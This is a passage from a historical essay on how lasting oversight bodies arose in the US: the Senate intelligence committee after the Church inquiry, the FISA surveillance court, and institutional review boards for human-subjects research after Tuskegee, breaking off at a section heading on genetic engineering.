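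For the final report, the committee split into two groups. Mondale led the work on domestic intelligence, and Walter Huddleston of Kentucky led the work on foreign intelligence. The volumes appeared in late April 1976, with 96 recommendations on domestic intelligence and 87 on foreign intelligence. The CIA got some material deleted, and Mondale and two other Democrats complained that the deletions hid the committee's concern about CIA activities that crossed from foreign into domestic affairs.

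The final report found that the agencies had mostly acted under presidential control, although Church had suggested in 1975 that the CIA was behaving like a "rogue elephant". It also put much of the blame on Congress for setting no clear rules and failing to watch the spending. The finding about presidential control mattered for reform because a stronger president might have restrained an agency that acted on its own, but abuses ordered by presidents called for a check from outside the executive branch.

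### The murder of Richard Welch

Gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, outside his home on December 23, 1975. An American magazine that campaigned against the CIA had named him, but as station chief in Peru, and his cover in Athens had already failed for other reasons. The congressional inquiries had nothing to do with his death, but Ford's press secretary suggested that they were to blame. The Church Committee received hundreds of letters and telegrams, some with only the word "Murderer!".

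In his second article for The Nation, which draws on the historian Kathryn Olmsted, Perlstein calls the administration's response to Welch's murder an orchestrated campaign. The aircraft carrying Welch's coffin circled for fifteen minutes so that it would land during the morning news. A former CIA officer organised about 600 retired colleagues to write letters and give speeches against the investigations. Perlstein is hostile to the administration, but these details do show that the murder was used deliberately. The House voted by more than two to one to suppress the leaked report of its own inquiry, the Pike Committee. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who supported reform, said in April 1976 that opinion in Congress had turned "full circle".

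### Five versions of one resolution

The Senate began work on a permanent committee in the middle of this backlash. On 21 January 1976, four weeks after Welch's death, Abraham Ribicoff's Government Operations Committee opened hearings on five proposals. Baker had introduced his a year earlier, four days before the Senate created the Church Committee, with 27 cosponsors ranging from the conservative Jesse Helms to the liberal Alan Cranston. It would have created a joint committee with subpoena power and barred spending on intelligence work that Congress had not first authorised by law. Church's proposal, which seven other members of the inquiry cosponsored, called for a Senate committee whose members would serve for at most six years. It also required the agencies to tell the committee about important covert operations in advance.

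Witnesses from the executive branch mostly supported a new committee. William Colby, the outgoing CIA director, wanted one as soon as possible, though he opposed advance notice of covert operations. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger preferred a joint committee and argued that concentrating oversight would reduce leaks because fewer people would know the secrets. On 18 February Ford adopted the Rockefeller Commission's recommendation and asked Congress for a joint committee. The administration stood to gain from the change, because the Hughes-Ryan amendment already required it to report covert operations to several committees and one would be easier to deal with.

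Opposition came largely from the Armed Services Committee, including its three most senior Republicans, Strom Thurmond, Tower and Goldwater. Goldwater said that existing committees could do the work if the Senate asked them to. He weakened this argument by admitting that members of Armed Services had chosen not to hear sensitive information for fear of accidentally revealing it.

On 24 February the Government Operations Committee unanimously approved its own text, Senate Resolution 400 (S. Res. 400). Kaiser's account shows that Baker's bill was a separate one, although the Senate Historical Office credits him with the resolution. The committee's text would have given eleven senators authority over legislation and budgets for all the main intelligence agencies and for the FBI's intelligence work.

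Two other committees then cut back the proposal. The Judiciary Committee removed the FBI from the new committee's jurisdiction, although seven of Judiciary's fifteen members dissented. The Rules Committee's chairman, Howard Cannon of Nevada, called the plan a "knee jerk reaction". Stennis testified that he was ashamed of some of what the CIA had done at home, but he refused to give up his committee's authority over intelligence. The Rules Committee voted 5–4 to replace the text with a plan for a select committee that could issue subpoenas but would have no authority over laws or budgets. Baker dismissed this version as an "impotent study group".

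Cannon's majority pointed out that the Watergate and Church committees had exposed abuses without any power to legislate. But both worked at the height of a scandal, when refusing to answer would have looked like guilt. A permanent committee has to get answers even when there is no scandal. Robert Morgan, a member of the Church Committee, said from experience that agencies largely ignored questions from committees without "legislative or monetary clout".

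In 1966 the Armed Services Committee had blocked Fulbright's resolution. Cannon could rewrite S. Res. 400, but he had to send it to the floor because the Senate had set deadlines. Church's bill had gone to Government Operations under a unanimous agreement that the committee would report by 1 March. The Rules Committee had to report by 20 March, a deadline the Senate later extended to 30 April.

Mansfield then asked Robert Byrd, his deputy as Democratic leader, to work out a compromise with Cannon, Church, Baker and Ribicoff. Byrd had voted for Cannon's version in committee, but he had said that the mood of the country demanded an intelligence committee of some kind. Cannon introduced the compromise on 12 May, with the leaders of both parties among the cosponsors. Armed Services held a hearing on it the next day but had no formal authority over the text. Senators proposed thirteen amendments,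 accepted ten, and passed the resolution 72 to 22 on 19 May.

### What the compromise gave up and what it secured

The reformers gave up exclusive control of intelligence oversight. Armed Services kept a joint role in overseeing military intelligence, and Judiciary kept one in overseeing the FBI. Sharing military intelligence was a large concession because, by Johnson's count, seven of the thirteen major intelligence agencies belonged to the Defense Department. If a bill concerned both the new committee and another, the second to consider it could ask for thirty days to examine it after the first had finished. Eight of the fifteen seats went to members of the four committees that had an interest in intelligence. The chairmen could not stop the new body, so they divided its authority, as Moe's theory predicts.

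In return, the committee got sole authority in the Senate over legislation and yearly authorisations for the CIA. An authorisation is a law that permits a programme and usually limits its cost, while a separate appropriation supplies the money. The committee could therefore refuse to approve something the CIA wanted, a power the Church Committee lacked and Cannon's substitute would not have granted.

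Members could serve for no more than eight years. Ribicoff argued that the limit would stop them from becoming apologists for the agencies. It also prevented anyone from controlling the subject for decades, as Russell and Stennis had. The Senate abolished the limit in 2004, after the commission on the September 2001 attacks argued that members needed time to build expertise.

The resolution also created a way to publish secrets against the President's wishes. The committee could vote to disclose information but then had to notify the President, and if the President objected, the full Senate would decide. Individual senators who disclosed secrets on their own risked censure or expulsion. The CIA welcomed this provision in its comments on the resolution. The committee has been reluctant to force a Senate vote on disclosure. In 2014 it asked the executive branch to declassify the summary of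 its report on CIA torture, and it published a heavily redacted version.

### Why it passed in 1976

Scandal explains the inquiry better than it explains the permanent committee. Without Hersh's story, it is hard to imagine 82 senators voting for an investigation within five weeks. But by May 1976 the public had lost much of its interest, and the murder of Welch had given opponents a powerful argument. Townley, who stresses public opinion, cites letters, editorials and senators who said that voters demanded action. But the letters to Church were divided, and senators on both sides of a debate tend to claim public support. The *Los Angeles Times* asked at the time why Americans were not angrier about the findings.

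After twenty years of preparation, the reformers had a familiar idea and an experienced advocate. Some details were also old, such as the reserved seats, which had been in Fulbright's 1966 plan, but the authority over budgets was new. Mansfield's earlier failures show that a prepared proposal achieves little while the chairmen can block it.

Several participants thought that the Senate itself had changed. The chairmen could no longer make other senators follow them. In 1956 they persuaded at least ten cosponsors to abandon Mansfield. In 1976 they won a 5–4 vote in one committee, but two weeks later that committee's chairman introduced the compromise. Ribicoff said that younger senators reflected the country better than older ones did, but age is a weaker explanation, since Ribicoff was 65 and Mansfield had first won election to Congress in 1942.

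The conduct of the inquiry helped too. Church sought agreement with the Republicans, even when Democrats complained about the concessions. The Levin Center says that all fourteen of the committee's reports had support from both parties, although Tower and Goldwater refused to back the final one. Some staff thought that Church's presidential campaign distracted him in the last months. The committee also kept its secrets well, and a leak after Welch's murder could have ruined the case for trusting senators with secrets. The House set up its own committee in 1977 after a much less orderly inquiry, so good conduct cannot have been essential to getting one eventually, but it probably helped the Senate to act first.

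The deadlines and the compromise seem to have made the difference in the final months. The deadlines brought the resolution to the floor while the findings were fresh, and the compromise conceded enough to the chairmen to split them. The executive branch's acceptance also mattered. Eisenhower had opposed a joint committee in 1956, but Ford asked for one. Although Ford did not get a joint committee, senators could no longer argue that the President thought a committee too dangerous.

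### How much the inquiry achieved

In *Challenging the Secret Government* (1996), a history of the investigations, Olmsted concludes that the secret agencies "clearly emerged as the winners". In her account, editors who had pursued Nixon became afraid of looking irresponsible, and Congress did not want to challenge the President over national security or take responsibility for what it might learn. The House suppressed its own report. In the Senate, Olmsted writes, only last-minute manoeuvring saved the new committee. Hersh was also disappointed, and said that despite their new information the investigators "didn't come up with much".

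Johnson took nearly the opposite view. In *A Season of Inquiry* (1985), a memoir and study of the committee, he credited the committee with a significant new era in relations between Congress and the executive. Schwarz told the Harvard Gazette in 2023 that the reforms had "held up pretty well", and valued the change in public awareness most. Both men worked for the committee and have an interest in its reputation. But Johnson later wrote that the intelligence committees fell into a "stupor" after the attacks of September 2001, and he considers congressional oversight largely disappointing. Johnson and Olmsted disagree mainly about whether 1976 was a turning point.

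Olmsted is right about the retreat, and the Rules Committee's vote is good evidence of it, but the claim that manoeuvring alone saved the committee goes too far. Government Operations unanimously approved a stronger version two months after Welch's murder, when the backlash was at its height, and the final margin was fifty votes. Even Cannon's substitute provided for a committee with subpoena power. By that spring the Senate was arguing more about how much power to give an intelligence committee than about whether to have one.

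The case that the inquiry failed is stronger when it is judged by its own recommendations. The committee had called a legal framework for domestic intelligence "the most fundamental reform necessary", but Congress never passed the comprehensive charter that reformers wanted. Richard Helms, who had directed the CIA during many of the abuses, asked where the great piece of legislation was. Congress did pass a narrower law on wiretaps in 1978.

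## How wiretapping abuses led to a surveillance law and a special court

The narrower law was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which President Carter signed on 25 October 1978. With a few exceptions, it requires the government to get a judge's order before it taps a telephone inside the United States to collect foreign intelligence. Presidents had authorised such taps without a judge's approval since 1940. The Church Committee's findings made the practice hard to defend, but its legal basis had begun to weaken several years earlier.

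### What the courts left unsettled

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and courts usually read it as requiring a judge's warrant. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not cover wiretapping. Congress made it a crime in 1934 to intercept and divulge communications, but the Justice Department decided that a tap was lawful as long as the results stayed inside the government. In 1940 President Roosevelt approved taps on suspected subversives and asked officials to limit them as far as possible to aliens. In 1946 the Attorney General asked President Truman to renew the order but left out the request to limit taps to aliens, and Truman approved it. By 1954 the FBI could plant microphones without asking the Attorney General whenever it thought the national interest required them. This history comes from the House Intelligence Committee's report *Foreign Intelligence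 Surveillance Act of 1978* (1978).

The Supreme Court reversed itself in *Katz v. United States* (1967) and applied the Fourth Amendment to electronic surveillance. In a footnote, the Court left open whether the government needed a warrant in national security cases. The next year Congress passed a law, usually called Title III, that set up a warrant procedure for criminal investigations. Congress also left the national security question open, declaring that nothing in the law limited the President's constitutional power to obtain foreign intelligence.

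The *Keith* case, named after the trial judge Damon Keith, settled part of the dispute over warrantless wiretaps. The government had admitted tapping a defendant in a conspiracy trial without a warrant. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights, which argued the case, the Justice Department maintained that the Attorney General's approval was enough in matters of "domestic security". The government also argued that warrant applications would leak and that security matters were too subtle for judges. The Supreme Court rejected the government's position in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), reasoning that officials whose job is to investigate should not be the only judges of when to use such methods. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the opinion, knew the argument about leaks well. As a practising lawyer, he had explained the government's need for secrecy in a newspaper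 article from August 1971, which Senator Edward Kennedy read out at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

*Keith* expressly left open what the government could do about foreign powers and their agents. After 1972 the FBI needed a warrant to tap a domestic radical, but nobody knew whether it needed one to tap an embassy or an American who worked for a foreign intelligence service. Three federal appeals courts said it did not. In 1975 the appeals court in Washington required a warrant for a tap of the Jewish Defense League, a domestic group that had harassed foreign officials, because the group was not working for a foreign power. Several of the judges also suggested that nearly all warrantless taps were unconstitutional.

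Amid this uncertainty, Justice Department lawyers spent part of 1976 and 1977 considering whether to prosecute NSA and CIA staff for past interceptions. They recommended against it and blamed "a 35-year failing of Presidents and the Congress", according to the National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers, *Wiretap Debate Déjà Vu* (2006).

### Why the Ford administration asked for a law

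Every year since 1973, members of Congress had introduced bills to require warrants. In 1974 the Justice Department replied, "We oppose these bills. That is it." Two years later Attorney General Edward Levi, a legal scholar Ford had brought in from the University of Chicago, drafted a bill with members of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Levi did not think the Constitution required a warrant to tap foreign powers and their agents, and he had said publicly in November 1975 that the government could lawfully do so without one. In testimony the following July, Levi (1976) argued instead that the law was scattered among statutes, court decisions and executive practice, and that Congress and the President together should make it coherent.

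In private, Levi made a more practical case to Ford. Telephone and telegraph companies had begun to refuse requests for help. Western Union would not cooperate in some surveillance, and Levi estimated that the government had lost about a third of its access to the communications of foreign diplomatic missions because companies refused to tap new lines. He told Ford that companies would be more likely to cooperate if they had a warrant, so the agencies would collect more than before. He also warned that the courts might eventually impose a warrant requirement anyway. But he gave most weight to Congress, because he thought the bill needed a warrant requirement to win broad support there, above all from Kennedy.

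Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, objected to requiring warrants to wiretap foreign diplomats. Levi had predicted that judges would approve these taps almost automatically. The State Department replied that, if so, the warrant's purpose was unclear. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA director, also objected, although he conceded that some companies would probably insist on a court order. Rumsfeld thought a written authorisation from the Attorney General would satisfy them.

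Ford's counsel, Philip Buchen, reported on 15 March 1976 that a White House meeting had left "no adamant opposition" to the draft, but the next day the State Department and Scowcroft sent Ford memoranda that still opposed it, and Rumsfeld called it premature. Connor (1976) recorded on 17 March, in *Proposed Legislation on Electronic Surveillance*, that Ford had sided with Levi on both disputed points. On 23 March Ford presented the bill to leaders of both parties.

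When reporters asked Levi that day whether the bill would have little impact on current surveillance, he agreed, according to the transcript in the White House's *Press Conference of Edward H. Levi* (1976). He added that he had become convinced that a warrant would reassure the public. He had already announced twice that no American citizen was then a target of a warrantless tap. The executive branch had already narrowed the practice it was offering to submit to a judge.

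### What changed before the final votes

Two Senate committees approved Levi's bill in 1976, but the session ended before the full Senate could vote. The Carter administration supported a new version in May 1977, and Attorney General Griffin Bell took over Levi's role. Over the next seventeen months, Congress changed the bill in several ways that mattered to its critics.

Levi's draft would have allowed the government to tap an American secretly working for a foreign power, even if the work broke no law. He argued that the purpose was to learn about foreign powers, not to punish anyone, and that a foreign agent could collect valuable industrial data without committing a federal crime. Civil libertarians wanted to require evidence of a crime. The final Act requires that the intelligence gathering involve "or may involve" a crime, which is a weak test but gives a judge something to check.

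The draft had also preserved whatever power the President had to order surveillance outside the bill's terms. The final Act instead made its procedures and those of Title III the "exclusive means" of conducting the surveillance they covered. Bell still believed that the President had inherent power to tap without a warrant, but *Rosen falsely claimed Carter's FISA signing statement*, from the liberal watchdog Media Matters, points out that he told senators this clause was particularly important. The House committee relied on a theory from a 1952 Supreme Court case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills. It reasoned that even if the President could act alone when Congress was silent, Congress also had authority over intelligence and could set a procedure that the President had to follow.

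The law also gave the agencies part of what Kissinger and Rumsfeld had wanted in 1976. The Attorney General could authorise surveillance of communications channels used only by foreign governments for up to a year without a judge's approval, as long as it was unlikely to pick up Americans' communications. The House committee justified this by saying that such taps did not affect Americans' rights and were among the most sensitive the government conducted.

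The Senate passed its bill by 95 votes to 1 on 20 April 1978, but the reform was more contested in the House. On 6 September the House provisionally accepted an amendment by Robert McClory, an Illinois Republican, that would have let the executive tap foreigners without a warrant. Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 1352* shows that the House reversed this decision the next day by 200 votes to 176. McClory then tried to send the bill back to committee and lost by 207 to 164, as Voteview also records. The House passed the bill the same day by 246 to 128, and in October it accepted the version negotiated with the Senate by only 226 to 176. If thirteen members had switched sides on McClory's amendment, it would have limited the warrant requirement largely to Americans, even though the administration supported the broader requirement.

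Not everyone who opposed the bill wanted fewer restrictions. Of the eighteen witnesses who testified publicly to the House committee, three rejected the bill altogether: Laurence Silberman, a former deputy attorney general; Charles Wiggins, a conservative Republican congressman; and Robert Drinan, a liberal Democratic congressman.

### One application to the original court

Suppose that in 1979 the FBI suspected an American engineer of passing military designs to a foreign intelligence service and wanted to tap her home telephone. The *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, as first passed, set out the procedure the FBI had to follow.

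An FBI officer would write an application under oath. The officer had to identify the engineer and give the facts behind the belief that she was an agent of a foreign power and that she was using, or was about to use, that particular telephone. The officer also had to describe the information sought, say whether agents needed to enter her home, list earlier applications concerning her and propose a time limit.

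The national security adviser, or another senior security official whom the Senate had confirmed, then had to certify that the FBI was seeking foreign intelligence and could not reasonably get it by normal investigation. The Attorney General had to approve the application personally. After both steps, the application went to one of seven federal district judges whom the Chief Justice had chosen for this work. Each served for up to seven years and could not be reappointed. The House committee had wanted a separate court that sat continuously in Washington, but the final Act added the task to the duties of existing judges and did not name their court.

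The judge heard only the government's side. To approve the tap, the judge had to find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds based on facts, for both of the FBI's beliefs. The judge could not consider an American a foreign agent solely because of political speech or other activity protected by the First Amendment. The judge could demand more information, change the terms of the order or refuse it.

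The judge could not refuse a tap on the grounds that it seemed unwise or unnecessary. Levi had argued that courts lacked the knowledge to decide what intelligence the country needed, and that officials would propose surveillance more readily if a judge, rather than they, had to answer for the need. Congress mostly accepted this, but if the target was an American, it let the judge reject a certification that was "clearly erroneous". An application to tap an embassy's own lines could leave out much of the detail, and the judge did not review its certification for clear error.

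The tap would also pick up the engineer's calls to her dentist and her mother. To protect such private conversations, the Act required the Attorney General to adopt rules called "minimisation procedures", which the judge had to check. The rules limited what the government could collect and keep about Americans, and normally prohibited it from passing on their private information. Reports had to omit an American's name unless readers needed it to understand the intelligence. Officials could keep evidence of a crime and give it to the police. Before the tap ended, the judge could check whether agents had followed the rules.

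An order against the engineer lasted at most ninety days, and an extension needed a new application and new findings. An order against a foreign government could last up to a year. In an emergency, the Attorney General could start a tap at once, but had to tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within twenty-four hours. If the judge refused, the government generally could not use what it had heard.

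A judge who rejected an application had to give written reasons, and the government could not take the same application to another of the seven judges. It could appeal to a panel of three judges and then to the Supreme Court. The engineer could not appeal an approved tap, because she would normally learn of it only if prosecutors wanted to use the recordings against her. She could then ask a court to exclude them, but if the Attorney General swore that disclosure would harm national security, the judge would examine the papers without her lawyer present.

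The House committee expected the procedure to work mainly by making officials more careful. It noted that judges had refused few criminal wiretaps under Title III and attributed this to the scrutiny applications received before they reached a judge. That is plausible, but refusals would be just as rare if judges approved every application. In testimony published by the Center for American Progress, a witness recalled that critics of the bill had feared such a "rubber stamp", but thought the law had held up over time.

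### Why a judge could review a wiretap

The procedure depended on the technology of the time. In 1978 a telephone line ran to a fixed place and usually served a few known people, and the government normally needed the telephone company's help to tap it. An application could therefore name one person and one line, a request narrow enough for a judge to check against the evidence.

Some of the NSA's work did not fit this pattern. In January 1976 the agency was intercepting radio signals between the United States and other countries, and Levi was still unsure how to treat the programme. He told reporters in March that the bill did not cover a "sweeping operation" outside the country that was "not targeted against particular individuals". In July he said that intercepting international communications raised problems that did not fit the bill's system, and that it would be a mistake to delay the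 bill until they were solved. So the Act covered international radio traffic only when the government deliberately targeted a known American inside the country. That ruled out a new watch list of domestic protesters, but not the large-scale collection from which the NSA had picked out their messages.

*The Ford Administration, the National Security Agency, and the "Year of Intelligence"* (2020), an article in the *Journal of Policy History*, argues that this exclusion was a deliberate way for the NSA to avoid meaningful regulation. In its account, the administration combined narrow legislation with broad executive orders, which made surveillance look lawful and led Congress to lose interest in a comprehensive law. The Ford papers support the part about narrow legislation but do not show that Levi's technical reason was a pretext. The House committee, which had no interest in protecting Ford,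 gave the same reason two years later for leaving out surveillance overseas, and it expected a separate bill on that soon. Whatever the motive, the exclusion lasted thirty years, until a 2008 law required a court order to target Americans abroad.

### The measures around the Act

FISA dealt with one technique in one country. Several weaker or narrower measures covered other intelligence work.

In 1976 Levi issued guidelines that tied FBI investigations of domestic groups to evidence of violence and crime. They partly substituted for the charter that Congress never passed, but a later Attorney General could rewrite them, and William French Smith relaxed them in 1983. Ford's Executive Order 11905 of February 1976 banned political assassination and limited what the agencies could collect about Americans. Carter's Order 12036 was stricter, but Reagan replaced it with Order 12333, which gave the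 agencies more freedom. Order 12333, as amended, still governs much of the surveillance that FISA does not cover.

The House committee had anticipated this in its report on FISA. It acknowledged that the Attorney General's secret rules already contained substantial safeguards, but noted that administrations had loosened such rules before. It also considered its own oversight an inadequate substitute, because a committee that keeps secrets cannot show the public what limits it is enforcing.

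Congress also strengthened its intelligence committees. FISA required the Attorney General to inform both committees fully about electronic surveillance every six months. In September 1978 Carter signed the first annual law specifically authorising spending on intelligence, through which the committees used their budget power. In his signing statement, *Intelligence and Intelligence-Related Activities Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1979* (Carter, 1978), he praised the committees' "cooperative effort" with the agencies. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 was part of a later authorisation law, which Carter signed on 14 October according to the American Presidency Project's *Signing Statements*. It gave the agencies a new duty to inform the two intelligence committees and, in return, made those two the only committees that had to hear about covert operations under the Hughes-Ryan amendment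 of 1974.

### Did the Act last because it served the agencies?

*The Documents Behind the Birth of FISA* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, calls legal protection for officials and telephone companies "the winning argument" for the bill. If that is right, FISA lasted because the people it restrained also needed its protection.

Much of the record supports this explanation. Companies were refusing to help with surveillance, and the Act protected them from lawsuits if they followed a court order. It made unauthorised surveillance a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, but gave a defence to officials who had relied on a court order. Intelligence officials told the House committee that the bill would make necessary surveillance easier. The CIA director, Stansfield Turner, could not say that it would make the agencies lose any vital information.

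But legal protection explains why the executive wanted a statute better than it explains why the statute included judges. In 1976 the State Department proposed a law that would have let the Attorney General approve taps on foreigners, and argued that this too would give companies confidence. The Defense Department endorsed the proposal, and the CIA director agreed. If the agencies had got the law they preferred, the court would have had a much smaller role. Lisa Graves of the American Civil Liberties Union made a similar point to CBS News in 2006, saying of Rumsfeld and his allies that "the fact is they lost". Ford's papers also list legal protection as one of several advantages, without showing which persuaded him, and Levi put more emphasis on winning votes in Congress.

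The evidence for self-interest is stronger after 1978. The Act required the intelligence committees to recommend each year for five years whether to keep, amend or repeal it, and after five years the House committee recommended keeping it unchanged. In testimony for the Justice Department, Gorelick (1994) supported, in principle, extending the court's procedure to physical searches of homes and offices, but insisted that the President could already order those searches without a warrant. An administration that believed this had little reason to seek a judge's approval unless it was useful, for instance in defending a search in court. Congress has amended the Act many times but has never repealed it. The latest amendment in the official compilation dates from April 2024.

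The agencies' interest in the court has limits, however, and the government bypassed it after the attacks of September 2001. The Act made this possible because it protected companies that had either a court order or the Attorney General's written certification that the law required no order. Rumsfeld had suggested in 1976 that the companies would be content with such a letter. The agencies therefore needed the court to protect the companies only as long as the Attorney General was unwilling to sign one.

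## Review boards for medicine and biology, with and without a scandal

Congress created its intelligence committees and the FISA Court after journalists and investigators exposed abuses, so neither case can show whether lasting oversight needs a scandal. Medical and biological research provides a better test. Congress gave American boards that approve research on people a legal basis after a scandal over a syphilis study. But scientists asked for rules on genetic engineering before it had harmed anyone, and Britain's regulator of embryo research has its origins in the birth of a healthy baby conceived through IVF.

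### Local review before Tuskegee

In 1953 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main medical research agency, began requiring committee approval for research on people at its own hospital. In February 1966 Surgeon General William Stewart required similar review at universities and hospitals with grants from the Public Health Service, the NIH's parent body. Before a project began, a committee of the investigator's "institutional associates" had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, how they would consent, and the risks and benefits.

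This policy followed smaller scandals. According to the National Academies' *Regulatory History*, the Public Health Service acted after reports of questionable research, including a 1963 study in which doctors in New York injected live cancer cells into poor, elderly patients without their consent. Also in 1966, the Harvard anaesthetist Henry Beecher charged in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hundreds of patients had not known they were the subjects of experiments. The article raised concern but brought no immediate action. *What's the Use?*, a history of American bioethics commissions, recounts that Walter Mondale, later a member of the Church Committee, held Senate hearings in the late 1960s on a proposed government body to study the new biology, but the House never responded.

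Historians disagree about how common local review was by then. The National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) reports that few institutions had a system for protecting research subjects. But when the sociologist Bernard Barber and colleagues surveyed 300 institutions with review boards, they found that 70 per cent of the boards predated the 1966 policy. Both statements can be true, because the survey left out institutions without a board. It also found that 34 per cent of the boards had never changed or rejected a project, which is a reason to doubt them.

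In 1967 the Public Health Service extended prior review to its own researchers. The rule formally covered the Tuskegee syphilis study, which the service's doctors had been running in Macon County, Alabama, since 1932.

### What the Tuskegee exposure changed

In the Tuskegee study, doctors observed several hundred Black men with syphilis to see how the disease developed without treatment. They deceived the men about this and left them untreated even after penicillin became available. Peter Buxtun, a whistleblower, passed documents to the Associated Press, which published the story on 25 July 1972. According to the National Academies, the study had apparently undergone some kind of ethics review. An ethics committee had also reviewed a study at Willowbrook, a New York state school where researchers deliberately infected intellectually disabled children with hepatitis. The exposures of 1972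 therefore showed that some researchers behaved badly and that review by colleagues could fail.

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which included the Public Health Service, appointed a panel to investigate the Tuskegee study. In 1973 Katz, Brown and colleagues, in *Report on Charge III*, asked how a review committee would have judged the study under the rules then in force. Committees had to weigh the risks to a subject against the importance of the knowledge, but the rules didn't explain how, and some of the Service's scientists still defended the study on scientific grounds. The rules also didn't specify how soon the doctors should have told the men about penicillin once it became available. Committees didn't publish their decisions, so each one had to answer the same questions for itself.

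The panel wanted to keep local review but put a permanent national board above it. This board would write detailed rules, publish important decisions, set up appeals and arrange insurance for injured subjects. The panel insisted that the board be independent of the department, which conducted and paid for too much research to judge it impartially.

Senators had already introduced two rival bills in 1972. Jacob Javits's bill would have put most of the department's existing requirements into law, while Hubert Humphrey's would have created an independent board with power to stop some research. Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, held hearings on Tuskegee in 1973, during the Watergate scandal. When Buxtun returned to his seat after testifying, the woman beside him whispered that three of Nixon's closest aides had resigned.

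The proposal for a strong national board failed. In the Hastings Center's *The Overlooked Father of Modern Research Protections*, which recounts Buxtun's testimony, Carl Elliott attributes the defeat to vigorous opposition from the medical establishment. He credits the proposal to Humphrey, while the National Academies credit it to Kennedy, but both say Kennedy then turned to the weaker bill that became the National Research Act.

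Meanwhile the department proposed regulations in October 1973 and issued them on 30 May 1974. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who later directed a presidential commission on bioethics, remembers the department as "scrambling to demonstrate to Congress that legislation was not needed". He wrote this in a comment on *National Research Act at 50*, a Hastings Center essay by Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf. Congress passed the Act anyway, by 72 votes to 14 in the Senate and 311 to 10 in the House, and Nixon signed it on 12 July 1974.

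At first the Act changed almost nothing for the boards. In *Protection of Human Subjects* (1975), the department announced that its May regulations needed only "minor, technical changes" to comply. The main one was to call the committees Institutional Review Boards (IRBs). The Tuskegee scandal led to a national commission on research ethics and turned a departmental policy into a legal duty, which a later secretary could not simply withdraw. Elliott calls the Act a "watered-down political compromise", which is fair compared with the board that Humphrey and the panel wanted. Instead of a national regulator, the researchers who had most to lose from one got local boards that included their own colleagues.

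### How a condition on grants spread the boards

In one long sentence, *Public Law 93-348* (1974) directed the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare to require proof of a review board from every institution that applied for a grant or contract for research on human subjects. The 1975 regulations made this routine.

A university with many projects filed a single "general assurance", a written promise to follow the rules, with a description of its board and procedures. An institution with only one project could file a "special assurance" for that project. A board needed at least five members of varied backgrounds. They could not all belong to the institution or to one profession, and members could not review work in which they had a conflicting interest. The department could approve an assurance, negotiate a better one or reject it. Once its general assurance was approved, a university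 only had to certify on each application that its board had reviewed the project. The department sent back applications without this certification.

Under this arrangement, the boards reviewed the research while federal officials mostly checked the boards' paperwork. The department did not have to search for unreviewed projects, because researchers applied to it for money and it could refuse them. The institutions supplied the reviewers, and many went further than the government asked. In Barber's survey, about 85 per cent of committees reviewed all clinical research at their institutions, whoever paid for it. By 2023 the United States had roughly 2,300 boards, according to a government estimate that Rothstein and Wolf cite. At the legal minimum of five members each, that makes at least 11,500 people, far more than Congress would likely have hired for a new agency.

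The grant condition also explains the system's gaps. It doesn't cover research done without federal money, and Congress has never extended it to all research. A university that wants a grant also appoints the board that can block the research. Rothstein and Wolf see a similar conflict in commercial boards, which depend on repeat business from the researchers whose work they review. Federal officials inspect only a small fraction of boards each year. The spread of the boards doesn't show how well they protect people.

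### The National Commission and the Belmont Report

Kennedy's allies had first proposed a permanent commission. The compromise was a temporary one with eleven members, exactly five of whom had to be researchers who had worked with human subjects. Capron (2017), in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, sees its creation as evidence that Congress did not trust the department to handle the problem itself. The Act also gave the commission limited power over the department by requiring the Secretary to publish each recommendation within 60 days, and then to accept it or publish reasons for refusing within 180 days. Capron considers a later commission's similar power weaker than it looked, because only Congress could enforce it and nobody was left to press for action once the commission had closed.

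The commission worked for four years and paid the University of Michigan to study the boards at 61 institutions. The researchers interviewed several thousand board members, investigators and research subjects. They found that boards had become much more active in demanding changes since 1969. But nearly all the changes to consent procedures were to the forms, and the revised forms were no easier to read. Within a few years of the Act, most investigators supported the system, though social scientists were less keen than medical researchers.

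The commission's best-known work began in February 1976 at a four-day retreat at the Belmont conference centre in Maryland. Congress had asked the commission to identify the basic ethical principles of research on people. One member, the theologian Karen Lebacqz, proposed seven principles, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin suggested an eighth. *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* (Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi, 2022) reports that Joseph Brady, another member, condensed them to three. In the final Belmont Report, published in April 1979, "respect for persons" means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't. "Beneficence" means limiting harm and increasing benefit, and "justice" means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. The report tied these principles to informed consent, the assessment of risks and benefits,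 and the selection of subjects, all of which a board can look for in a study's protocol, or written plan.

The Belmont Report is famous, but its effect on the law is less certain. The health department and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rewrote their rules in 1981 in response to it, according to the National Academies' *Introduction, Background, and Definitions*. Nagai and colleagues traced the drafting of those rules and concluded that the report did not shape their basic sections. The commission's separate report on IRBs seems more likely to have influenced them. It recommended a faster procedure for low-risk studies and clearer rules on written consent, and the FDA withdrew a draft regulation after that report was published.

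Other federal agencies still had their own rules. In December 1981 a successor body, the President's Commission, asked all of them to adopt a common set based on the health department's, and thought they could do it in 180 days. Fifteen departments and agencies published the common set, now called the Common Rule, almost ten years later, on 18 June 1991.

The National Research Act had also provided for a permanent advisory council to watch over the rules after the National Commission closed. According to Capron's comment, the department decided that the President's Commission made the council unnecessary. That commission closed in 1983. Later presidents created and dissolved several bioethics commissions, the last of which held its final meeting in 2016. Meanwhile, the local boards kept multiplying because every new grant application needed one.

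### Genetic engineering: rules before any harm

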